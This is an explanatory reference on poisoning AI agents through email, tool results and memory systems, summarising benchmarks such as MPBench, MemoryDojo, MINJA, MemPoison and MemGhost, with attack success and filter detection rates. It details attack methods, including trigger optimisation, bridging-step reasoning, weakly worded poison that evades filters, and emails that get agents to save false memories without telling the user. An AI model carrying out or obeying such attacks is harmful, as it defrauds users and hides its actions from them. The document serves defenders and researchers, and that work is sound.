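# Data Poisoning of AI Agents and How to Check Whether It Reached the Model's Weights, Caches or Memory

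## Where an agent pipeline stores information

Data poisoning means planting false or malicious data in the material a system learns from or later relies on. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model calls tools such as an email client or a browser, reads the results and decides the next step. Anyone who can send the agent an email can add text to the model's input, and some of that text may remain after the session in saved notes, caches or the model's weights.

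Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers opens an email that appears to come from a regular supplier. It contains a false notice that the supplier has changed banks and wants all future payments sent to a new account. Someone in the finance department spots the fraud later that day and closes the session. The operator (whoever runs the agent) now has to find out whether anything from the email is still stored anywhere that could affect the next day's payments.

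*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, describes a similar case in which an email passes off "forward outgoing invoices to this address" as the user's own preference. An agent that saves the preference may leak every later invoice, even long after the email has dropped out of the conversation, whereas an agent without memory may leak only one.

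### The path of one request

The user's request goes to the orchestration layer, which passes it to the model server. The model's output returns to the orchestration layer, which calls a tool and sends the result back to the model server. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer, and then the pipeline writes to memory.

When a user types "pay this week's invoices", the request goes first to the orchestration layer, the software around the model that assembles its prompts, routes requests, runs tool calls and reads and writes memory. This software looks up saved notes that seem relevant and builds a prompt. According to OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching, a prompt starts with the provider's hidden system message, followed by the tool definitions, the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls and their results. The whole prompt has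 to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

The prompt then goes to the model server, the machines that hold and run the model. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new tokens one at a time. It can read an inbox only by outputting a request for a tool call. The orchestration layer carries out the call, appends the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back. The false bank notice enters as a tool result, in the same stream of tokens as the user's words. Nothing in the stream separates instructions from data, which *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists among the structural weaknesses of agents.

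An agent can save a note through an ordinary tool call. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude requests file operations, such as creating or editing a note, and the developer's application performs them on storage the developer controls. In later sessions, Claude automatically receives an instruction to check its memory directory before doing anything else.

Other systems write to memory once the session is over, whether or not the model asked for it. Yang and colleagues put this cycle in two equations:

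cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here M is the content of memory, xₜ is the user's request in session t, and cₜ is the notes that the retrieval step ρ finds for that request. τₜ is the record of the whole session, and U is whatever extraction, rewriting or merging the memory system does at the end. The second equation is the one that should worry the operator, because the session record includes every tool result, so the memory system receives the fraudulent email even if the agent ignored it.

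### The stores

Long-term memory is the stored text that an agent writes itself and reads back in later sessions. Dash and colleagues divide it into three kinds by content. Factual memory holds things like preferences and policies, and would include a supplier's bank details. Experience memory holds past actions and their results. Procedural memory holds reusable sets of steps, often called skills. They rate procedural memory a more damaging target because the agent executes what it finds there. They identify four ways content enters memory, ranging from an explicit "remember this" to an automatic summary.

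When a long conversation nears the context window's limit, software replaces it with a summary, a step known as compaction. If the summary keeps the new account number from the fraudulent email, the agent can still act on it after the email's text is gone.

Caches hold either intermediate results or finished answers. The KV cache, which the model server keeps, holds intermediate results. For each token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model uses when it processes later tokens. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) writes these as K = HW_K and V = HW_V, where H is the layer's internal representation of the text and the two W matrices are part of the model's weights. An agent resends nearly the same prompt at every step, so servers keep the keys and values instead of recomputing them.

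A server normally reuses cached keys and values only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. According to *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the design notes for the open-source model server vLLM, vLLM identifies each block of tokens by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block and everything before it. Keys and values computed from the fraudulent email are therefore reused only if the email appears again in the prompt at the same position, in which case the model would have processed it anyway. vLLM's notes and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* both state that this kind of caching doesn't change the model's output, which assumes that the software works as designed. An answer in a vLLM forum thread, *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, warns that later prompts with the same beginning may reuse a corrupt entry and repeat the error.

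A semantic cache returns a saved answer, or saved computation, when a new question resembles an old one, even if the two don't match exactly. If a colleague asks for the supplier's account number, the cache may return the answer the agent gave that morning, when the fraudulent email was in its context. The colleague's prompt contains no trace of the email, and neither does long-term memory. Zhu and colleagues study a shared store in which any user can save an entry and the system picks the closest matches for the next user's question. Its entries are keys and values that can carry the influence of text the system has thrown away, so the reassuring argument about exact prefixes no longer applies.

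The weights are the numbers learned in training that define the model, and a saved version of them is a checkpoint.

| Store | How long it lasts | What normally writes to it | Who can read it | How to reset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | One request, but the orchestration layer resends the conversation at each step | The orchestration layer, from user messages, tool results and retrieved notes | The model during that request, and the orchestration layer | Start a new session with an empty history |
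| Long-term memory | Until someone deletes it or an expiry rule does | The agent, through the orchestration layer; sometimes a scheduled background process | Every agent and session with access to the store | Delete the entries or roll back to an earlier version |
| Summaries and skill files | A summary: the rest of the conversation, or longer if saved. A skill file: until someone replaces it | Compaction for summaries; developers, outside authors or the agent for skills | Sessions that continue the conversation; every agent that loads the skill | Rebuild the summary from a clean history; restore a trusted copy of the skill |
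| Semantic cache | As long as the operator's expiry and storage settings allow | The application or model server, after answering | Any user of the shared cache whose question is similar enough | Remove the affected entries or empty the cache |
| KV cache | Minutes to a day or so at hosted providers; on a self-hosted server, until it needs the space | The model server, while it processes a prompt | Requests with an identical beginning, within one organisation or a smaller group | Wait for expiry, or clear it on a self-hosted server |
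| Weights | Until someone deploys another checkpoint | Training | Every request to the model uses them; people with access to the server can copy them | Redeploy a trusted checkpoint |

The KV cache row covers systems with different expiry and sharing rules. By default, Anthropic's entries expire five minutes after their last use, with an option of one hour. For OpenAI's newer models, developers choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, but OpenAI may keep an entry for longer, so an operator can't assume that it has gone once the minimum has passed. Some older OpenAI models keep entries for up to 24 hours. Anthropic never shares entries between organisations, and on some platforms it also separates workspaces within an organisation. vLLM sets no expiry time and discards the least recently used blocks when it needs room. Its operators can clear the cache, switch it off, or add a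 secret "salt" to requests so that only those with the same salt share entries.

Long-term memory varies most in who can read it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which several agents can share one store with different permissions. A company-wide store might be read-only, while each user's own store accepts writes. The service also logs which agent and session each memory came from, and in the supplier case that log would be one of the first things to check.

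### Why the weights stay the same and the behaviour may not

A model produces an answer by running the prompt through a long series of calculations that use its weights but don't change them. Changing the weights takes a separate process, training, which adjusts each one slightly to move the model's output closer to a target. For example, telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights (Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*).

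A model can use what it has just read even when its weights don't change. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, gave four small open models batches of 50 examples built around invented words, which the models could not have met in training. With the examples in the prompt and the weights fixed, all four models recalled the facts perfectly across 300 tests. When the researchers instead trained the same examples into the weights for 2 or 20 steps and left them out of the prompt, recall never rose above 5%.

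So even if an agent recites the fraudulent account number perfectly, that is no evidence that the number is in its weights, because the agent could have read it in the prompt. The poor result for training is weaker evidence, because the models had at most eight billion parameters and were trained only briefly. Longer training on repeated text can certainly put facts into weights. Answering a prompt usually leaves the weights unchanged, but Niu and colleagues describe systems with "test-time training", which update parameters, or a small temporary module, before they answer. An operator needs to know whether the model in use does this.

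If the payments agent behaves differently the next morning, the most likely reason is a saved note. That note may not have been written during the session. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes back over past sessions and reorganises memory, either automatically or after a developer's review. A false bank notice that the agent never saved could, in principle, enter memory this way overnight.

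The weights may also have changed through training on user interactions. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, turns these interactions into training signal and produces a new checkpoint of its Composer model every five hours. Composer doesn't learn while answering, but an interaction can still affect the weights of a later checkpoint.

Two more ordinary explanations need to be ruled out, neither of which requires any store in the table to be poisoned. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. The email may also still be in the inbox, where the agent will find it in tomorrow's session.

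### Naming an attack by the store it leaves changed

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The instructions stay in the context window and are gone when the session ends, but completed actions, such as a payment, are not undone. In memory poisoning, the planted content remains in long-term memory. Dash and colleagues stress that an injected instruction has to be in the context every time it is to work, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write. Cache poisoning alters a semantic cache or KV cache. Training-data poisoning alters the weights, sometimes creating a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. One email could do all of these if the pipeline saves it to memory, caches an answer based on it and later trains on the session.

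The stores also differ in when an attack takes effect. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources and sorted 284 distinct attacks by mechanism. Of 57 prompt injection attacks, 52 took effect when the agent processed the attacker's content. Of 34 attacks on memory and retrieval databases, 31 took effect only when the agent later retrieved the content. These counts describe the research literature, not real incidents, and some of the pattern comes from how the researchers defined their classes. Still, an operator who checks only the session in which the attacker's content arrived would miss the effects of most attacks on memory.

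Their backdoor class also includes triggers hidden in skills, workflows and chat templates. A trigger in a skill file is stored as poisoned text, so replacing the weights with a clean copy would not remove it.

### Seen, acted on, stored

People investigating a case like this tend to fail to separate three questions: whether the model received the poisoned data, whether it acted on that data, and whether the data remained in any store.

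The email has reached the model if its text was in a prompt that the model processed. It may not get there, for trivial reasons. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a user asked an agent about the week's meetings. When the malicious instruction was in the calendar result, the agent went on to call the email tool with the attacker's address. When the instruction was in the contact list instead, the agent read the calendar, answered and stopped, because it didn't need the contacts. The instruction never reached the model in that second run, so the agent did not resist the attack, even though it looks that way.

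An agent can act on the poison several steps after reading it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) defines exposure and compliance separately. The "exposure state" is the agent's context at the first step that contains the injected tool output. The outcome is 1 if the agent complies at any later point in the task and 0 if it doesn't. The experiment rebuilds the exposure state exactly and runs the agent from it many times to measure how often the same exposure ends in compliance.

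Neither answer shows whether anything was stored. An agent can refuse the fraudulent instruction and still pass the email to its memory system in the session record, or it can pay the wrong account and save nothing. A retrieval database that indexes all incoming mail may hold the email before any agent has opened it. Yang and colleagues therefore inspect memory directly after the session, using a second language model as judge, and classify what they find as an exact copy, a rewritten version that keeps the meaning, a fragment, or nothing. A rewritten version is harder for our operator to find than an exact copy, because a search for the account number would miss a note such as "supplier has moved banks, use the details in the latest email".

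An assurance that "the model's state is clean" may not help much either, because the phrase has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, model state means the weights and the caches. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, makes the same division, grouping the KV cache with the weights and putting stored text in a separate family. The broad sense also includes the stored text (memory, summaries, skill files and retrieval databases). This reference uses the broad sense because content can move between weights, caches and stored text. In the design that *MemOS* (2025) proposes, the system turns frequently used notes into cached keys and values, and may eventually train the stable ones into the weights. After deleting the false bank notice from such a system's memory, an investigator would still have to check the caches and the weights.

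## How poisoned content gets into an agent's memory

Once someone has closed the session and deleted the email, the false bank notice can affect later payments only if something saved it. Whether anything did depends on what triggers a write to memory and who decides what the entry contains. Dash and colleagues use these two questions to distinguish four write channels. They assume an attacker who can plant text in emails, web pages, documents and tool results, but can't edit the memory store, pose as the user or see the agent's reasoning, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on.

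### Four ways a write happens

The simplest way to get content into an agent's memory is an explicit command. A user types "remember that I prefer morning meetings" and the agent saves the preference. The command triggers the write and supplies the content, so the agent exercises no judgement. An attacker can exploit this by putting a command in an email, because it looks much like a command from the user once both are in the prompt. After the model decides to save an entry, typically nothing checks it before it reaches storage.

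Many agents also have a standing policy in the system prompt, such as "save anything relevant or important". The model then decides whether any incoming content qualifies, so an attacker can get content saved without including a command to save it. For example, a payments agent should remember a genuine change of bank details, and a policy this vague gives the model no reason to leave out a false one. Models are also unreliable at identifying which source in a prompt a statement came from, so they can give a line from a stranger's email the same weight as something the user typed.

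Compaction can carry poisoned content into long-term memory when the agent saves the resulting summary there. The software triggers compaction at a set point, such as when the context window is nearly full or the session ends. The compaction prompt and the model that writes the summary determine what it contains. Compaction prompts rarely include an instruction to treat outside text differently from the user's own words, so the model keeps whatever seems important from either. An attacker can partly control the timing, because a long enough document can trigger compaction while the poisoned text is still in the context.

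Some agents turn a finished task into a reusable skill. The trigger is something about how the task went: the workflow was new, the agent recovered from an error, the user corrected it, or it simply succeeded. The agent decides whether the task deserves a skill and which steps go into it. If an attacker has managed to slip a harmful step into the task, the skill will include that step, and nothing inspects the file before the agent saves it. (When a user asks for the skill, Dash and colleagues count this as an explicit command, because the request triggered the write.)

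The bank notice could get into the agent's memory in any of the four ways. The email might contain a line asking the agent to remember the new account. Even without such a line, the agent might save the notice under its standing policy, or the account number might end up in a summary. If the agent pays one invoice to the new account without an error, it might save those steps as its procedure for paying that supplier.

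### Six kinds of attack

Dash and colleagues sort attacks on these channels into six classes.

- **Explicit command insertion** puts an instruction to save something into outside content.
- **Conditional command insertion** makes the instruction depend on a routine reply from the user, such as "yes", so that the write seems to have the user's consent.
- **Salience-driven compaction poisoning** repeats a claim, often in different words, so that the summary treats it as important.
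- **Policy-conformant fact injection** presents a false statement as useful knowledge and leaves the standing policy to do the rest.
- **False precedent insertion** plants an invented record of a job that went well, in the format the agent uses for its own past work.
- **Skill-procedure insertion** gets a harmful step into a task that the agent then turns into a skill.

The last two are more similar than their names suggest. Dash and colleagues illustrate them with almost identical files, each describing a successful set-up job that included a download from the attacker's address. In one case the agent saves the description as past experience, and in the other it writes a skill.

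A more useful distinction for an operator is whether the poison is worded as a command. Strong-signal poison contains command language, such as "remember", "always" or "from now on", which a filter can look for. Weak-signal poison reads like an ordinary fact, policy or work record. Dash and colleagues put compaction poisoning and both kinds of command insertion in the strong group and the other three classes in the weak group. The strong label fits compaction poisoning least well, since their templates for it range from blunt instructions to claims written in the document's natural voice.

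The bank notice is weak-signal poison because real suppliers also change banks and announce it in much the same words. A filter that reads only the email can't tell whether the notice is fake, so the finance department would have to phone the supplier to check.

### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built the MPBench benchmark to measure how often these attacks work. Each of its 3,240 test cases gives the agent an ordinary task, such as reading a file or dealing with an email, with one piece of poison in the material. After the session, a language model acting as judge searches the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the judge finds one, so it measures only whether the poison was written to memory. The agent then gets a related question in a new session. The retrieval success rate is the share of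 successful writes that influence the agent's answer or actions.

The two agents were OpenClaw and Hermes, both open-source personal assistants, with default prompts and memory settings. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The average attack success rate was 50.46% and the average retrieval success rate was 41.05%. Neither figure describes either agent well:

| Attack class | Write channel | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: followed, if written | Hermes: written | Hermes: followed, if written |
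|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | Command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Compaction poisoning | Compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Fact injection | Standing policy | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | Standing policy | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill procedure | Skill creation | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% |
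| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates in each row gives the share of all cases in which the agent both saved the poison and later followed it. Averaged over the classes, this share is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Compaction was the easiest channel to exploit on both agents. The margin was narrow on OpenClaw, where 45% of compaction attempts led to a write, compared with an average of 43% for the two command attacks. The agents differed most on the standing policy, where an average of 20% of attempts led to a write on OpenClaw and 69% on Hermes. OpenClaw doesn't create skills from its own experience, so the skill attack applies only to Hermes.

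Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' designs. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and its compaction threshold is only 2,200 characters, which an attacker's text can easily reach. It also loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw has to search for an entry, and this accounts for much of the difference in the "followed" columns. They conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are proportionally easier to poison. It is plausible that such agents are easier to poison, and the shared model helps the comparison, but two agents that differ in many ways are not enough evidence that the effect is proportional.

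On OpenClaw, blunt commands led to a memory write in 18% of cases, oddly fewer than false precedents, which contain no command. Commands that waited for the user's "yes" led to a write in 68%. The apparent consent probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of command, although the benchmark doesn't isolate its effect.

Since poison and prompt injection arrive by the same routes, an operator might hope that a prompt-injection filter would catch both. Dash and colleagues tried four of them, without modification, on poisoned and harmless inputs:

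| Filter | Poison caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Strong-signal poison caught | Weak-signal poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than poison, so it did worse than random guessing. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its guard, did best by a wide margin but still missed more than half of the weak-signal poison.

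Retraining or adapting three of the filters for memory poisoning had mixed results. PIGuard's overall detection rate rose to 47.7%, but it caught slightly less of the strong-signal poison than before. PromptArmor got a little worse. CommandSans seems to have improved meaningfully, since its false alarms fell from 45% to 8.7% while it caught more poison, though Dash and colleagues see no meaningful improvement in any of the three. No retrained filter caught half of the weak-signal attacks.

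The benchmark has limits that affect all these numbers. It used only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the agent received the poison next to the user's question, in a block labelled as untrusted outside data, rather than through a tool call. The label could make an agent more cautious than it would be in practice, but the agent also couldn't overlook the poison, as it might if it had to open the right email first. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. A language model wrote the test cases from templates, and a determined attacker would probably put more work into a single email.

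### From access to the store to ordinary questions

Early research assumed a much more powerful attacker, and *AgentPoison* (2024) let the attacker write directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base. The attack pairs a planted entry with a trigger, a short phrase chosen so that questions containing it retrieve that entry. On average, 81.2% of triggered questions retrieved the poison, and 62.6% ended with the effect the attacker wanted. Performance on normal questions fell by only 0.74%. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) notes that the attack poisoned less than 0.1% of the entries. These results are a good measure of what poison can do once it is in the store, but they don't show how it gets there. The attack also requires someone to put the trigger into the victim's question.

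Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, dropped both assumptions. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers. The agent saves past questions and its reasoning in a memory that all users share. When a new question comes in, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as worked examples.

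An attacker may want questions about patient A to return the records of patient B. A normal question about A wouldn't lead the agent to B, so the attacker adds a false explanation to the question of why A's data is now under B. The agent repeats this link as the first step of its reasoning, which Dong and colleagues call a "bridging step", and saves the whole exchange in memory. The attacker then asks again with a shorter explanation, and the agent retrieves the earlier exchanges as examples and makes the same false link. After several rounds, the attacker can leave out the explanation, and the agent saves a normal-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B. The agent is likely to retrieve this exchange when another user asks about A.

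Dong and colleagues tested this on a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each pair of victim and target, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 to 50 ordinary ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the malicious record, and 76.8% of later victim questions led to the attacker's reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one medical database to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, except for the question-answering agent, whose accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

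The high injection rate is weak evidence about the agent's judgement, because the medical and question-answering agents saved every record and the shopping agent saved every task it had completed correctly. The attacker only had to get the reasoning right. Competition from other records matters more. On the medical database where the attack was weakest, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100, but it held up on the other database and in the shopping agent. MINJA also requires a shared memory or access to the victim's account, and our operator's supplier has neither and can only send email.

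### Attacks by email

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who sends one email and never learns what happened to it. They count the attack as a success only if the agent saves the false memory, its reply to the user does not reveal this, and the memory changes its behaviour in a later session.

They trained a small language model, MemGhost, to write such emails. The training used a simulated agent and rewarded emails that got the agent to save a chosen memory without mentioning it. They also built WhisperBench, a set of 108 cases with a real mail server and inboxes that each contain one malicious email among harmless ones. They used 52 cases for training and held out 56 for testing.

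The attack succeeded more often when the user was not watching. In the background mode, a scheduler wakes the agent to check the inbox, and the software decides whether to notify the user. In this mode the attack succeeded end to end in 87.5% of cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked for the inbox check and read the reply, the figures were 75.0% and 48.2%. Five hand-written styles of attack, built around a plain request to save something silently, never succeeded against either model.

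With the user present, MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of cases, but the full attack succeeded in only 21.4% because the model kept including its internal reasoning in the reply. Zhang and colleagues point out that this flaw worked as a crude defence, and that the attack is easier to hide in models that keep their reasoning out of the reply.

The researchers then tested a cautious user, who asks the agent to report what it checked and what it did. The attack's end-to-end success rate against OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. Asking for a report takes little effort, but it mainly makes the attack harder to hide. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user has to read the report and delete the entry.

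Existing defences didn't do much better. The input filter DataSentinel missed 92% of the emails. AgentDoG, which examines the whole trace of a task, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw, though only 40% of those on the Claude agent. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still saved the false memory about half the time.

Two features of the benchmark probably raise its success rates. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidate memories and kept the 108 that changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when inserted directly into its memory. The 87.5% rate therefore applies to false memories already known to work on that agent. The test also starts with the email already in the inbox, past any spam filter, although most filters would let through an email sent from a supplier's compromised account.

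MemGhost needs a specially trained model, but the GhostWriter attack needs only emails and calendar invitations. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested messages written for 16 office scenarios on five memory systems, with four models each, after every agent had processed a simulated working week. About 98% of the attempts put the poison into memory, and it later changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

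The 98% is much higher than the 8% of cases in which false facts got into OpenClaw's memory in MPBench, because most of the systems that Torres and colleagues tested save every interaction in some form. The only two below 100% were Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the content before they store it and sometimes lose the poison in the process. For comparison, Torres and colleagues also sent the agents a standard prompt-injection text from another benchmark. It entered memory about as often but hardly ever had an effect in a later session, partly because it wasn't written to match a later request.

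Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in a directive version, which gives orders, and a descriptive one, which states false facts or makes polite requests. A detector that asks a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection caught 85% of the directive versions and 6% of the descriptive ones. DataFilter caught none of either. In MPBench, the same detection method with a different model caught 84% of attacks with strong signals and 43% of those with weak signals. The gap therefore appears in two independent sets of attacks, and it is wider in the Torres set, which was written for realistic office email. But the descriptive attacks succeeded much less often at making an agent exceed its permissions, apparently because the agents treated the requests as optional.

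*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.5, and found that false memories about how an assistant should behave were generally easier to plant than false memories meant to make an agent take an action later. The results also depended strongly on the software around the model, including how it displays documents and which text it treats as trusted.

### Memory systems that select and rewrite

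Many memory systems use a language model to extract what seems worth keeping from a conversation, rewrite it as short facts and discard the rest. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *MemPoison* that this makes older attacks much less effective. They gave three agents 2,000 harmless memories each and ran AgentPoison, adapted to work through conversation. With a store that kept text verbatim, it succeeded on 43% to 72% of triggered questions. With LangMem and Mem0, two systems that select and rewrite, it never got above 2%. MINJA, another older attack, reached at most 45% with the verbatim store and 14% with these two systems.

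A trigger phrase unrelated to the planted claim looks like noise, so the system may drop it. The system may also save the trigger and the claim as separate facts, or reword the trigger so that later questions no longer match it. MINJA depends on a chain of reasoning, but the system may keep only parts of it.

Wang and colleagues' attack, also called MemPoison, exploits these habits. It links the trigger and the false claim in one sentence, so the system is likely to keep them as one fact. The trigger resembles a name, because language models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite text. An optimisation step also adjusts the trigger so that texts containing it have embeddings close to each other and far from those of other texts. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that retrieval systems use to compare texts by meaning, so only questions with the trigger retrieve the poisoned entry.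 With one poisoned entry from a single message, the attack succeeded on 77% to 95% of these questions across three selective systems.

This selection does not test whether a claim is true. Wang and colleagues also submitted the false claims without any trigger, and all three systems saved them in at least 87% of attempts. Retrieval never returned these entries for the test questions, which is why the attack needs a trigger. The bank notice would probably not need one, since a question about paying that supplier would already match it.

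The model that writes to memory can affect an attack's success more than the memory system does. Wang and colleagues tested their attack on Hermes with seven models, entering a harmful medical recommendation in the chat as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded every time with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.5, in 71% of cases with GPT-5.4, and in 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. But when a separate memory system wrote the memories and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from retrieved memories, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases.

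Wang and colleagues infer that safety training helps a model refuse to store harmful content, but helps much less once the agent retrieves that content as its own memory. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so this single comparison is only suggestive. Still, results for the same agent ranged from 12% to 100%, so MPBench's reliance on one model looks like its most serious limitation. An operator who wants to know how exposed an agent is should test it with the model that writes its memory, which may be different from, and cheaper than, the one that responds to users.

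### Attempts by real companies

All of these results come from laboratories. The best public evidence of attempts outside the laboratory concerns marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant promotional content in the assistants' memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

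A simpler method than any described above is for a company to put a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt containing instructions to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also contained whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools that their makers advertise as a way to improve a site's visibility in AI answers.

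Dash and colleagues would class this as an explicit command, but it falls outside their threat model because it arrives as the user's own message. A defence that treats outside content as untrusted would let it through. The user did click the button, but few people would expect a summary button to edit their assistant's memory.

Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many changed an assistant's memory. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The method also biases the count. Every prompt in the sample openly told the assistant to remember something, and the searches Microsoft recommends to security teams look for words like "remember" and "trusted", so they would miss a company that planted a flattering claim as a plain statement of fact.

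## How stored poison affects later sessions

Suppose the false bank notice did get into the agent's memory. Nobody loses money until a later session retrieves the note and the agent acts on it, so the chance of harm in that session is a product of three rates:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

In an invented example, the attacker gets a note into memory 80% of the time, later sessions retrieve it in 40% of those cases, and the agent acts on it in 50% of the cases where it is retrieved. The attacker then gets a payment 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16). An attack that always gets its note into memory does worse if later sessions retrieve the note only 20% of the time, because 1.0 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is measured on just the cases that passed the previous step. Some benchmarks merge steps, such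 as MPBench by Dash and colleagues, which combines retrieval and action.

The 16% applies to a single later session, but a note written once can cause harm in every later session. If the write rate is 0.8 and each of ten later sessions then carries an independent 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of harm, each has a 0.8 chance of passing without harm. The chance that at least one goes wrong is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 71%. Real sessions aren't independent, since a note that fits one invoice probably fits the next. Still, the same attack can look mild or severe depending on whether a study counts sessions or whole series of sessions.

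### One poisoned tool result in five memory systems

In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues measure each step over long series of tasks, which they call trajectories. The 155 trajectories each have 3 to 60 tasks from four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack. Every task is a separate session with a fresh context window. The researchers add poison to one tool result, normally in the first session, and don't intervene again, so the poison can affect later tasks only through memory. The attacker's goal depends on the domain, such as a $10 transfer to the attacker's account in banking or a recommendation for a particular hotel in travel.

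Ninety-three of the trajectories stay in one domain, and 31 mix all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed tasks after about 50 sessions of harmless conversation have filled the memory.

The five memory systems store different things. A-MEM keeps a note on each session and links related notes. Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Letta has a small "core" memory that is always in the prompt, plus archives that it searches. Mem0 extracts short facts. Memora also extracts facts, but links them to the session they came from.

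For trajectory j, let sⱼ be 1 if memory contains the poison in any recognisable form after the poisoned session, and 0 otherwise. For each later session t, uⱼₜ is 1 if the retrieved notes contain poison, and zⱼₜ is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. With N trajectories, and nⱼ sessions after the poisoned one in trajectory j, the measures are:

Insertion rate = (1/N) Σⱼ sⱼ

Retrieval rate = Σⱼ Σₜ uⱼₜ / Σⱼ nⱼ

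Task-level reach = Σⱼ Σₜ zⱼₜ / Σⱼ nⱼ

Behavioural reach = (number of trajectories with zⱼₜ = 1 at least once) / N

Task-level reach is the share of later tasks that the attacker affects, and behavioural reach is the share of trajectories in which the attacker succeeds at least once. The retrieval rate's denominator includes trajectories in which nothing reached memory, so the rate already accounts for the write step. Multiplying it by the insertion rate would count that step twice.

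These are the results for the single-domain trajectories with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. The first figure in each cell is for plain poison and the second for an optimised version:

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Acted on, if retrieved | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 23% → 47% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 23% → 30% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |
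| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 24% → 64% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 14% → 29% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 24% → 32% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |

Four of the systems stored plain poison almost every time, but their task-level reach ranged from 8% to 21%. Graphiti keeps the full text of each session but returns only the facts it has extracted. In one banking trajectory, the stored text contained the poison word for word, but the returned facts left it out. An investigator searching the stored text would find an attack that the agent had not seen in that query. In Memora, by contrast, a search that matches a harmless fact can follow the link back to the poisoned session and put the whole session in the prompt.

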